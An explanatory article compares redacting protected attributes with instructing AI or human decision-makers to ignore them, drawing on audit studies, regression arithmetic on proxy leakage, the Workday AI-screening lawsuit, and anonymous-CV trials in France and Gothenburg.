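# Redacting Information or Telling AI to Ignore It: Two Ways to Keep Decisions Free of Bias

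## The two strategies and how bias is measured

Employers, lenders and schools increasingly use AI to help make decisions about people that should not depend on race, gender or background. They commonly try to keep such a characteristic out of the decision in one of two ways. Suppose Maria Keller applies for a job as a payroll manager. Her application includes her name, the pronouns "she/her", ten years of work with a two-year break in the middle, and a line about captaining a women's rugby team at college. The employer can delete her name and pronouns before giving the application to the AI, or it can give the AI the whole application and add the sentence "ignore the candidate's gender".

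Redaction means removing information from a file before the decision-maker, human or machine, sees it. Researchers also call this blinding or anonymising. Instructed disregard means leaving the information in view and telling the decision-maker not to use it. To redact gender, whoever prepares the file has to find everything that reveals it, and the decision-maker reads what is left. Instructed disregard takes almost no preparation, but the decision-maker has to know what influence gender would have had and decide as though it had none. This is hard for anyone who does not believe they were biased in the first place.

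Gender in this example is a protected attribute, a characteristic that the decision should not depend on. The rugby team is a residual cue, something left in a redacted file from which a reader can infer the protected attribute. Colleges, hobbies and postcodes can also be residual cues, which some writers call proxies. A file's recoverability is how accurately a reader or a model can make this inference. High recoverability is the main reason removal can fail even in principle.

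Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, which are AI systems trained on text that write replies to a written request, called a prompt. When an employer screens applicants with a language model, the prompt typically contains the job description, the application and scoring instructions. The employer can add a sentence telling the model to ignore certain information, or redact that information from the application before including it in the prompt. Older screening and credit software computes a score from fixed fields and can't follow written instructions, so redaction is the only one of the two strategies that works with it.

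US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, whatever the motive. An employer who acts on a belief about a group's average productivity is as liable as one who dislikes the group. Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule burdens one group more without adequate justification. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) gives an example of each from lawsuits by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. In one, staff at a retail chain told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In the other, a trucking firm used a physical abilities test that allegedly had a disparate impact on women. Redaction and instructed disregard both address only disparate treatment. Neither would remove a rule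 such as "mark down every break in employment", which would count against Maria Keller even if nobody knew she was a woman.

### The paired test

Comparing the shares of men and women an employer hires does not show whether the employer discriminates, because the applicants may differ in ways that the employer can see and the researcher cannot. A paired test avoids this problem by submitting two files that differ only in a signal of identity and comparing the decisions. Researchers can also assign names to résumés at random, so that over many résumés only the name can explain a difference in decisions.

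Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They usually sent four to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among Black Americans and rare among white Americans, and the other a name with the opposite pattern. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for those with Black-sounding names.

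Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale between 2019 and 2021. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Each job received up to eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. Within 30 days employers had contacted 25.1 per cent of the white applicants and 23.0 per cent of the Black ones; with other characteristics held constant, the gap was 2.1 points. The gap varied widely between firms, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who pools results from several decision-makers or AI systems can therefore miss substantial biases that cancel each other out.

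Both experiments measure callbacks rather than job offers, and they signal race through names, which some employers may miss or may also read as a sign of social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether callbacks were related to the education of mothers who gave their children these names, and found little relation. A more important limit for comparing redaction with instruction is that the paired test isolates the effect of the signal the researcher swaps, and doesn't measure the effect of cues that stay the same in both files. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random within each city, so a Black name was no more likely than a white one to come with a poor neighbourhood. Applicants from wealthier or whiter neighbourhoods still got more callbacks. Among real applicants, race and address are related, so an employer who deleted the names and kept the addresses would have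 kept part of the disadvantage.

### Gaps and ratios

Suppose an employer submits each of 100 applications twice to the same screening system, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The decisions in this table are invented.

| Decision on the pair | Pairs | Women's versions advanced | Men's versions advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advanced | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the man's version advanced | 12 | 0 | 12 |
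| Only the woman's version advanced | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither advanced | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 34 | 42 |

The gap in percentage points is one selection rate minus the other, here 42 − 34 = 8 points in favour of men. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 34 ÷ 42 = 0.81. US regulators use the ratio in their "four-fifths rule", under which a figure below 0.8 suggests possible disparate impact. The rule is meant for groups of real applicants, and applying it to paired files only expresses the size of a difference.

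The gap is a net figure. Gender changed the decision in 16 of the 100 pairs, twelve times against the woman and four times against the man, and the gap counts only the difference of eight. If the split had been eight and eight, the gap would have been zero, but the system would have been just as sensitive to gender. The pairs with differing decisions also determine how far to trust the result. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which ran the paired test on fourteen language models, uses McNemar's statistic, (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c), where b and c are the two counts of differing pairs. Here it comes to 49 ÷ 16, or about 3.1, short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level. A thousand pairs in the same proportions would give 39, well above that threshold. Small in-house audits will therefore often miss a bias of this size.

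The gap and the ratio can also support different conclusions. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 0.67, well below four-fifths. Kline, Rose and Walters's contact rates give 0.92, well above it, although the gap in percentage points is about two-thirds as large as in the earlier study. The ratio is higher mainly because employers contacted far more of the applicants in the later study, which makes a similar gap a smaller share of the total. A ratio of 0.92 does not rule out discrimination by the companies. The applications differed systematically only in the name, so a gap of any size is evidence of disparate treatment.

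### Three meanings of "free of bias"

People who call a decision free of bias may mean that swapping the identity in the file would not change it, that it matches the decision the system would have made without the protected information, or that different groups get equally good outcomes. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

The paired test measures whether a decision stays the same when one detail, such as the name, is swapped. Redaction passes this test almost by definition, because two files that differ only in the name become identical once the names are deleted. Any difference between the two decisions can then come only from randomness in the system, so a clean result doesn't show whether details left in the file, such as the rugby team, affect the decision. With instructed disregard, the names stay in the files, so the test can detect whether they affect the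 decision.

The blinded baseline is the decision the same system makes when the protected information was never in its input. This is the most literal reading of "ignore the candidate's gender", which is to decide as you would have without knowing it. In the invented example, if the system advances 42 of the 100 applications once the names are removed, women were being penalised. If it advances 34, men were being favoured. The paired test alone cannot distinguish these cases. It also cannot detect an instruction that makes the system more lenient towards everybody. If both versions now advance 50 times, swapping the names makes no difference, but the added instruction has changed at least eight decisions for reasons unrelated to gender. An instruction may also produce over-correction, an adjustment for bias that ends up favouring the other group, for example by advancing 46 of the women's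 versions and 40 of the men's.

Blinded baselines are hard to get from humans, because a recruiter who has read the name cannot forget it on demand and a second recruiter is a different judge. They are easier to get from a language model, because the employer can give only the redacted file to a fresh instance of the same model, which serves as a blinded copy. Redaction aims at the blinded baseline directly, while instructed disregard tries to reach it with the information still in view. If the redacted file still contains cues to the removed information, the baseline is not fully blind.

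Neither strategy aims for equal outcomes across groups. Real applicants differ in experience, schooling and address, partly because of earlier discrimination, and a system that is perfectly blind to race will reproduce those differences in its decisions. An employer could equalise selection rates by adding points for one group, but then swapping an applicant's identity would change the decision.

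Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, show how much the standards can differ. They scored about 10,000 real pairings of candidate and job with nine language models. They used both strategies at once, removing names, locations and contact details with software and instructing the models in the prompt not to judge on protected attributes. They counted a candidate as selected if the score reached the model's median. GPT-4o selected 76.6 per cent of Asian candidates and 59.3 per cent of Native American ones, a ratio of 0.77. Across the nine models, the lowest ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and eight of the nine fell below four-fifths. Without paired files, it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the gaps came from cues left in the files or from differences in the candidates' work histories.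 The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model came out best in the comparison, with a ratio of 0.96.

### AI in current use and the Workday case

Lenders use statistical models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and they approve and price loans based on those estimates. Testing companies have scored essays by machine for decades, and some teachers now use language models to mark or comment on students' work. More than 80 per cent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal. The European Union now classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

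The lawsuit in that report is the first broad challenge to AI screening software in the United States. Workday sells personnel software to other companies. One of its features extracts the skills from a job posting and an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used Workday's platform. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims proceed, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Some rejections had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application,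 which made automatic screening plausible.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval to a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, a step that requires little more than plausible allegations. To win on disparate impact, the applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue and prove that it caused the disparity.

Workday's public defence is close to a claim of redaction. The company told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". The plaintiffs in effect allege that residual cues remain. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out people on "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment, Claims Journal reported. The following month Workday failed to win an immediate appeal of a ruling that lets applicants bring disparate-impact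 claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue as nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability, and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those 15,000 people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages. Redaction in general can create this problem. If an organisation never records a protected attribute, neither it nor anyone who wants to sue can compute a selection-rate ratio for that attribute. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has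 yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

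## What theory predicts when information is removed or ignored

When Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications, it is appealing to a standard that computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. A system meets this standard if the protected attribute is not among its inputs. Anyone can check this by reading the list of inputs, and the standard fits the common intuition that people cannot discriminate on what they do not know.

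In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) made what has become the usual objection to deleting an input, which is that other inputs can carry the same information. They call this redundant encoding. For example, deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had predicted this from the preferences of his male friends. The information can be spread over years of browsing, with no single input revealing it, and can affect decisions without anyone knowing it is there. In Fagan's (2025) examples, a lending model that ignores race may turn down people who went to a particular high school, and a promotion model that ignores sex may mark down employees who take more paternity leave.

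The objection shows that an attribute can leak back into a decision. For a simple statistical model, we can also calculate how much of the original bias comes back.

### How much of a penalty returns

Suppose a company fits a model to its managers' past ratings of staff, and that on average

rating = βx + γa

Here x is something the company may legitimately use, such as a test score, and a is 1 for women and 0 for men. β is how much the rating changes with each point of x, and γ is the difference between a woman's rating and a man's at the same x. If managers marked women down, γ is negative.

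The company now deletes a and refits the model by least squares, the standard method, which chooses the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. The refitted model cannot use a, but it can use whatever x reveals about a. Write â(x) for the best linear prediction of a from x. The part of a that â(x) misses is uncorrelated with x, so the model can do nothing with it. The blind model therefore predicts

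βx + γâ(x)

The penalty γ is still there, but it now multiplies a guess at the person's gender, â, instead of the gender itself, a. The resulting gap between women and men is γ times the difference between their average guesses. That difference equals the covariance of â with a, divided by the variance of a. Because â is a least-squares prediction, its covariance with a equals its own variance. The difference is therefore the variance of â divided by the variance of a, which is R², the usual measure of how well x predicts a. The group penalty thus returns at a fraction R² of its original size.

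Suppose β = 2 and γ = −1, with equal numbers of women and men. x has a variance of 1 within each group and averages one point lower for women. The variance of a is 0.25, the overall variance of x is 1.25, and their covariance is −0.25. Each extra point of x lowers the guess â by 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2, so the weight on x rises from 2 to 2.2. R² is 0.25² ÷ (0.25 × 1.25), which is also 0.2. With a included, the model predicts ratings that are 3 points lower for women on average, 2 from x and 1 from the penalty. The blind model's gap is 2.2 points, 0.2 more than the 2 points from x, so 20 per cent of the penalty remains.

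The blind model also penalises the wrong people. If x is measured from the overall average, the deduction is 0.9 for anyone two points below it and 0.1 for anyone two points above. A man with a low test score receives most of a penalty that managers had imposed on women, and a woman with a high score avoids most of it. If women had averaged one point more on x, the weight on x would have fallen to 1.8, and the same 20 per cent would have returned through a smaller reward for high scores.

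When R² is 0.9, 90 per cent of the penalty returns, so deleting the attribute achieves very little. A single input would need average scores six standard deviations apart to predict gender that well, but many weak inputs can do it together. If the model has 36 inputs, each as weakly related to gender as x was and unrelated to one another within each group, their joint R² is 0.9. Deleting gender then changes the weight on each input by only 0.025, and an auditor who examined the inputs one at a time would find nothing alarming. This is an example of redundant encoding, and it supports Prince and Schwarcz's argument in the *Iowa Law Review* in 2020 that discrimination through proxies becomes a more fundamental problem as models improve and data accumulate.

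Removing a protected attribute from the training data can lead a model to use an input that never influenced the original decisions. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) gives the example of loan clerks who set interest rates by salary and race and ignore postcodes. A model trained on their decisions with race deleted puts weight on the postcode, in proportion to its correlation with race. Although the clerks did not practise redlining, the model introduces it, and redlining means denying credit to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

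Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, predict who will fail to appear in court among 50 Black and 50 white hypothetical defendants. In their example, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. When the model includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. When race is removed, a record adds 70.7. The average gap in predicted risk between the groups is 60 points with race included and 35 with it removed. The gap would be 27 if the weight on a record had stayed at 54.1, so the larger weight restores about a quarter of the direct effect of race.

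In these examples, the arithmetic is the same whether γ reflects prejudice or a real difference in outcomes. People disagree about which of the two should be called proxy discrimination. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys definitions, some based on statistical association and others on causal effect or intention. Comparing an input's weight with and without the attribute in the model has the advantage that an auditor can compute the difference. In the test-score example, x has a weight of 2 in its own right and an additional 0.2 as a stand-in for gender.

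### Averaging the attribute out

Deleting every input that correlates with the attribute would remove the extra weight, but Yang and Dobbie point out that almost everything correlates with race in the United States. They reviewed eight prediction tools used in policing, bail, sentencing and parole. All eight exclude race, and several also exclude education or employment, but all eight use criminal history.

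Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a remedy that keeps the correlated inputs. The organisation first fits the model with the attribute included, so that each input's weight reflects only its own predictive value. When it scores people, it replaces each person's value of the attribute with the population average. In the test-score example, the prediction for both women and men becomes 2x − 0.5, which restores the weight of 2 on x. Pope and Sydnor used data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers to illustrate how this method eliminates proxy effects and preserves more accuracy than banning the contentious inputs.

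Yang and Dobbie used records from New York City's pretrial system to test a version of this method and another that estimates the weights from white defendants only. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

The remedy leaves the 2-point gap that comes from x itself, even if women score lower on x because of earlier discrimination. It works fully only when the attribute adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If x matters more for one group than for the other, a single weight on x has to blend the two groups' weights. The organisation also needs the attribute in its training data, and many do not record it. Finally, someone has to be able to fit the model and set the attribute to its average, which an employer who rents a language model cannot do.

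### Removal before training and removal at decision time

In the cases so far, the organisation refits its model after deleting the attribute, as a lender does when it builds a new credit model. An employer who deletes names from applications before passing them to a language model does not refit the model. The developer has already set its weights using text full of names, pronouns and descriptions of people, and deleting Maria Keller's name from her application does not change them.

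Whether a penalty returns then depends on what the model does with the details that remain. If it draws no conclusion about gender from the women's rugby team, that detail brings back no penalty. If it makes the best possible estimate of gender and applies the penalty in proportion, the share that returns is again R². The share can be larger if the model acts on the likelier gender instead of weighing the odds. Suppose, in the example with test scores, that it treats everyone with below-average x as a woman and everyone else as a man. If scores follow a normal distribution, it will be correct about 69 per cent of the time, and 38 per cent of the penalty will return instead of 20. Researchers have measured how well removed information can be recovered from several kinds of file. These measurements indicate what a model could infer, but not whether it makes the inference or how heavily it relies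 on it.

The weights a model gives to the remaining details may also be biased already. If the model learned from text in which mostly women take career breaks and employers hold those breaks against applicants, it may penalize Maria Keller's two-year break more than it should, even without inferring anything about her. Redaction would then produce the blinded baseline as intended, but that baseline would contain part of the bias. An employer who trains the model further on its own past hiring decisions, with the names removed, has the same problem as the lender.

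### When blindness harms the group it should protect

The leakage described so far makes redaction less effective, but still better than leaving the attribute in. In other cases, ignoring the attribute makes decisions worse. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering and whose weaker students go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that knows only the majority's habits and ignores group membership will look for talent in finance, and so pick the minority's weaker students.

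In an invented example, 20 of 100 applicants belong to a minority, and half of each group is strong. In the minority, eight of the ten strong applicants studied engineering and eight of the ten weak ones studied finance. In the majority, the proportions are reversed. An employer that cannot see group membership finds that 34 of the 50 finance graduates are strong, against 16 of the 50 engineers, so it hires the finance graduates. It therefore hires half of each group, which gives a perfect selection-rate ratio of 1. Yet only two of its ten minority recruits are strong, and it has turned away eight strong minority engineers. An employer that could see group membership would have hired 40 strong people instead of 34. The blind employer may also conclude from its recruits' performance that minority applicants make poor employees. Dwork and colleagues warn that an organisation can accidentally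 create this kind of bad track record.

A milder version occurs whenever a decision-maker would read a detail more generously if they knew whose it was. This may be why anonymised CVs hurt minority applicants in a French field experiment. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) gives an example from the courts. Women reoffend less than men with the same criminal history, age and drug use, so a risk score that ignores gender overestimates the danger women pose. Including gender would allow courts to detain fewer people, especially women, without making the public less safe.

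Redaction can also do harm by removing the wrong thing. Statistical discrimination means judging a person partly by the average of their group because information about the person is incomplete. A decision-maker who has a score s for an applicant, and believes that the applicant's group averages m, will estimate the applicant's quality as

λs + (1 − λ)m

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the score. Take two applicants who both score 70, from groups that the decision-maker believes average 60 and 50. With λ = 0.5 the estimates are 65 and 60. Hiding the group would make them equal. Hiding the score and leaving the group visible would make them 60 and 50, which doubles the gap. An employer who deletes Maria Keller's employment dates to conceal her career break, but leaves in the women's rugby team, runs this risk. A recruiter who believes that women take long breaks can no longer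 see that hers lasted only two years.

### Arguments over using the attribute

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue for similar reasons that blinding an algorithm to race is misguided. They think an organisation should make its predictions as accurate as possible and address fairness in how it uses them, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. A university that wants to admit more Black students still has to decide which ones, and it will choose better if its model accounts for how grades and test scores predict success among Black applicants in particular. In their college admissions data, including race could increase both fairness and efficiency.

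Blindness also makes some faults harder to find. Hertwig and colleagues describe a widely used medical algorithm that selected patients for extra care without using their race. It used past healthcare costs as a measure of need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it gave them lower risk scores than white patients who were equally ill. Removing race could not correct this, because the error came from using costs to measure need. An auditor needed the patients' race to discover it. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues more generally that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect and may make it worse.

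The moral case against using the attribute is that two people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same decision. In Yang and Dobbie's example, the model that includes race gives a Black defendant a risk score 33 points higher than a white defendant with the same record. The score's accuracy on average would be little comfort to the Black defendant, because he cannot change his race and the figure describes what other people did. Some legal scholars whom Yang and Dobbie cite regard classifying people in this way as a harm in itself, regardless of its consequences. There is also a practical worry that an organisation allowed to use race to help a group could also use it against that group.

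US law leans towards this side. Regulation B, which governs consumer credit, bars lenders from using race, sex or marital status in statistical credit scores. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) warned that courts would probably treat many technical methods for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. Courts had increasingly rejected giving race any formal numerical weight in university admissions, whatever the purpose. In 2023 the Supreme Court went further and ended race-conscious admissions. Kim replies that a design that takes race into account does not necessarily discriminate, and that courts should ask whether it does before applying the strict rules on affirmative action.

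Averaging the attribute out is easier to defend than separate thresholds. It uses race or gender to estimate the weights, but two people with the same file get the same score. It therefore respects the moral objection as well as redaction does, and it removes more of the bias. Yang and Dobbie argue that it is consistent with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, although lawyers generally consider any use of race suspect. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for separate thresholds, which treat two people with identical files differently and need their own justification.

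### Disregard as an estimate

Following an instruction to ignore gender means doing something like averaging it out. In a regression this is arithmetic, because the influence of gender is a separate number. Recruiters and language models have no such number to look up, so they have to estimate what they would have decided without knowing the person's gender. Christian and Mazor (2026) call this counterfactual self-simulation in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

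Let b be the amount by which knowing the applicant's gender moves a score away from the blinded baseline, and let b̂ be the decision-maker's own estimate of b. Subtracting b̂ gives

corrected score = blinded baseline + (b − b̂)

The outcome depends on the error b − b̂. Suppose a model would give Maria Keller's application 70 points without any sign of gender, 66 as it stands, and 72 with a man's name and pronouns.

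| Correction | Woman's version | Man's version | Gap | Average distance from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 72 | 6 in favour of men | 3 |
| Exact | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Too small | 68 | 71 | 3 in favour of men | 1.5 |
| Too large | 74 | 68 | 6 in favour of women | 3 |
| Equalises the scores but raises both | 75 | 75 | 0 | 5 |

Someone who does not think they are biased sets b̂ to zero and corrects nothing, while someone anxious to appear fair may set it too high and over-correct. The last row shows general leniency, which a paired test cannot detect and which leaves the scores further from the blind decision than no correction would. Christian and Mazor therefore measure the distance from the blinded baseline as well as the bias between groups.

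Correcting the average bias is not enough either. If gender bias lowers one woman's score by 4 points and leaves another's unchanged, adding 2 points to both removes the average bias but leaves each score wrong by 2. A sound correction needs a separate estimate for every file. Correcting is even harder when the fact has changed how the decision-maker reads everything else. A recruiter who knows that Maria Keller is a woman may assume her career break was maternity leave and see her captaincy as a sign of toughness, so there is no single amount to subtract.

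Hertwig and colleagues study deliberate ignorance, the choice not to seek out available information, which avoids the estimate altogether. After German reunification, citizens of the former East Germany could read the files that the secret police had kept on them, and probably most of those with files chose not to. Some, including the novelist Günter Grass, did not want to learn an informer's name because it would have turned them against someone whose reasons they could not know. They did not trust themselves to read the name and then disregard it. US criminal courts have a rule that applies the same precaution. They generally exclude a defendant's criminal record from the evidence when deciding guilt, but consider it when sentencing.

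People have to choose deliberate ignorance before they read the information, and it can serve bad ends, as when sports officials and schools chose not to look into signs of child abuse. Hertwig and colleagues also report three suggested reasons why organisations so seldom use blinding: inertia, the fear that people will no longer be able to draw on their experience, and the assumption that people can ignore biasing information once they have seen it.

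## Field experiments with anonymised job applications

Several governments have tested anonymised applications on real vacancies. Many studies had found substantial discrimination in hiring (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012, *Anonymous job applications in Europe*), and hiding applicants' names looked like a simple remedy. The results conflict, with minority applicants getting more interviews in the Swedish city of Gothenburg but fewer in France.

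### The French experiment

In 2006 France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the decree needed to enforce it. In 2009 the state employment agency, Pôle Emploi, began a voluntary trial instead. The economists Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon evaluated the trial and describe its procedure in *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme* (2011). The trial covered eight of France's hundred or so departments. When a firm with more than 50 employees asked the agency to preselect candidates for a job of more than three months, an adviser could invite it to take part, explaining that it had an even chance of receiving ordinary or anonymous CVs.

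The adviser then chose a first batch of suitable candidates before a random draw decided which kind of CV the firm would see, because an adviser who already knew the outcome might have chosen different people. Some advisers made the draw too early, and the researchers excluded vacancies where the rules had been broken. For the anonymous vacancies, the agency removed the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. J-PAL is a research centre that runs randomised trials of public policies. The body of the CV, including any gaps between jobs, was unchanged. The agency also arranged the interviews, so recruiters learned who the candidates were only when they met them.

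Of the firms invited, 62 per cent accepted, which gave 1,005 participants. The researchers used agency records and telephone surveys to follow 1,268 candidates for 598 jobs. They counted people as minority candidates if they were immigrants or children of immigrants, or if they lived in a deprived neighbourhood. The 2011 report gives these chances of getting an interview:

| Candidates | Ordinary CVs | Anonymous CVs |
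|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| All other candidates | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |
| Women, when the recruiter was a man | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 |
| Men, when the recruiter was a man | 1 in 5 | 1 in 13 |

Minority candidates were selected for interview at 0.80 times the rate of other candidates when firms saw ordinary CVs, but at only 0.27 times the rate when the CVs were anonymous. Firms held about as many interviews either way, so redaction in effect transferred interviews from minority candidates to everyone else. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, the gap in interview rates grew from 2.4 to 13 percentage points, and the gap in hiring rates grew by 3.7 points. The government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results.

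Women's results depended on the recruiter's sex. Male recruiters strongly favoured men when they could see names, but favoured women when they could not. This reversal extended to hiring, where women's chances with a male recruiter rose from 1 in 167 to 1 in 17 under anonymity and men's fell from 1 in 34 to 1 in 59. Female recruiters favoured women, but less strongly, and younger recruiters favoured younger candidates. Because these preferences offset one another, anonymity did not improve the average chances of women or older candidates.

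The figures by recruiter are less reliable than the overall result. Splitting 1,268 candidates by type of CV, candidate's sex and recruiter's sex leaves an average of about 160 in each group, so a few hires could change the odds considerably. Oddly, male recruiters who could not see gender interviewed female candidates more than twice as often as male candidates. Either these women had stronger CVs or chance played a large part.

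### Why minority candidates lost interviews

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) offers two explanations, which work together. One is that firms chose whether to join the trial. Participating firms that received ordinary CVs were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as firms that had declined to take part, although the two groups looked similar in most other respects. If the participating firms were already inclined to favour minority candidates, anonymity stopped them from doing so.

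Every firm in both groups had volunteered, so self-selection cannot have distorted the comparison between ordinary and anonymous CVs, but it does limit which employers the result applies to. A compulsory scheme would also include firms that discriminate against minorities, where redaction might help applicants.

Self-selection alone cannot explain a gap of 13 points either. If minority candidates' CVs had looked as strong as everyone else's, hiding their identity would have brought the gap close to zero, however much the firms had favoured them before, so something in the body of the CV must have counted against them. The other explanation is that recruiters had been making allowances for it before identities were hidden. Minority candidates in the sample more often had interrupted work histories. A recruiter who sees an address in a deprived neighbourhood may put a gap between jobs down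 to a shortage of work there, but may take it as a sign of low effort or ability if the address is hidden.

In an invented example, recruiters deduct 10 points for a gap in employment, but only 3 if they know that the candidate comes from a deprived area. All the minority candidates come from such areas and none of the others do. Half of the minority candidates have a gap, compared with a fifth of the others. Minority candidates lose an average of 1.5 points with ordinary CVs and 5 with anonymous ones, while the others lose 2 either way. Redaction therefore puts minority candidates 3 points behind, even though no recruiter held their background against them.

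The French data partly support this explanation. Participating firms that could see candidates' identities gave less weight to gaps in work history and other negative signals when the candidate belonged to a minority. A general preference for minority candidates would have helped those with and without gaps alike, so this pattern suggests that firms made allowances for gaps in particular. But the researchers randomised the type of CV, not the gaps, and candidates with gaps may differ from others in ways the data do not record. The evidence that redaction did harm at these firms is therefore stronger than the evidence about why it did.

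Firms receiving ordinary CVs might also have treated minorities unusually well because they knew researchers were watching, which would have made anonymity look more harmful than it was. Behaghel and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it. They also found that firms filled their vacancies equally often and equally fast with both kinds of CV, and kept similar shares of recruits after the trial period. This is a coarse measure of quality, but it gives no reason to think that firms had been hiring worse people by making allowances for minority candidates.

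### Gothenburg

Gothenburg's city council wanted to improve immigrants' chances of getting municipal jobs, and between October 2004 and June 2006 two of its 21 districts used anonymous applications. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) compares 62 vacancies in these districts with 47 in a third that recruited in the usual way. Altogether 3,529 people applied, mostly for work in schools, nurseries, social services and health care.

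Applicants to the two districts filled in a form about their education and experience, along with their normal application. The form had an instruction not to name their school or university, because the name would identify many immigrants. Personnel staff checked the forms and passed them to the manager who would choose the interviewees. The manager received the full applications only after making that choice.

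The assignment was not random, because the two districts had volunteered, and they had fewer immigrants among their residents than the comparison district. The researchers therefore measured the gaps between groups within each vacancy, adjusting for how well each applicant's education and experience matched the advertisement. They then compared these gaps between the anonymous and the ordinary vacancies.

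| Gap in percentage points | Ordinary vacancies | Anonymous vacancies | Estimated effect of anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, women compared with men | −6.0 | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Interview, non-Western compared with Swedish origin | −8.9 | −0.4 | +8.4 |
| Job offer, women compared with men | −3.8 | +2.9 | +6.7 |
| Job offer, non-Western compared with Swedish origin | −2.1 | −2.4 | −0.3 |

The interview penalties disappeared for both groups. A penalty of 8.9 points is large, since roughly a fifth of all applicants got an interview. Women kept their advantage through to job offers, but non-Western applicants did not. However, these estimates rest on only 167 offers. The estimate of −0.3 for non-Western applicants has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the study cannot rule out a sizeable gain or loss for them.

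Ordinary vacancies attracted 45 applicants on average and anonymous ones 23, possibly because the extra form put people off. The two groups of applicants may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Among non-Western applicants, those with weaker credentials seem, if anything, to have favoured the anonymous vacancies, which would make the benefit look too small. The effect on non-Western applicants was also larger in the district whose population most resembled that of the comparison district, which makes it less likely that differences between the districts produced the result.

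### Trials in other countries

Other trials are harder to interpret. IZA World of Labor's review *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* describes one German and two Dutch experiments, as well as government trials in Canada and Australia.

| Trial | Participants | Assignment | Result at first selection | Result at job offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2006–07 | Departments of one city's administration | By department | No gap for minorities with anonymous applications | No gap with either kind of application |
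| Germany, 2010–11 | Eight public and private organisations | Selected departments | Depended on the organisation's earlier practice | No firm estimate |
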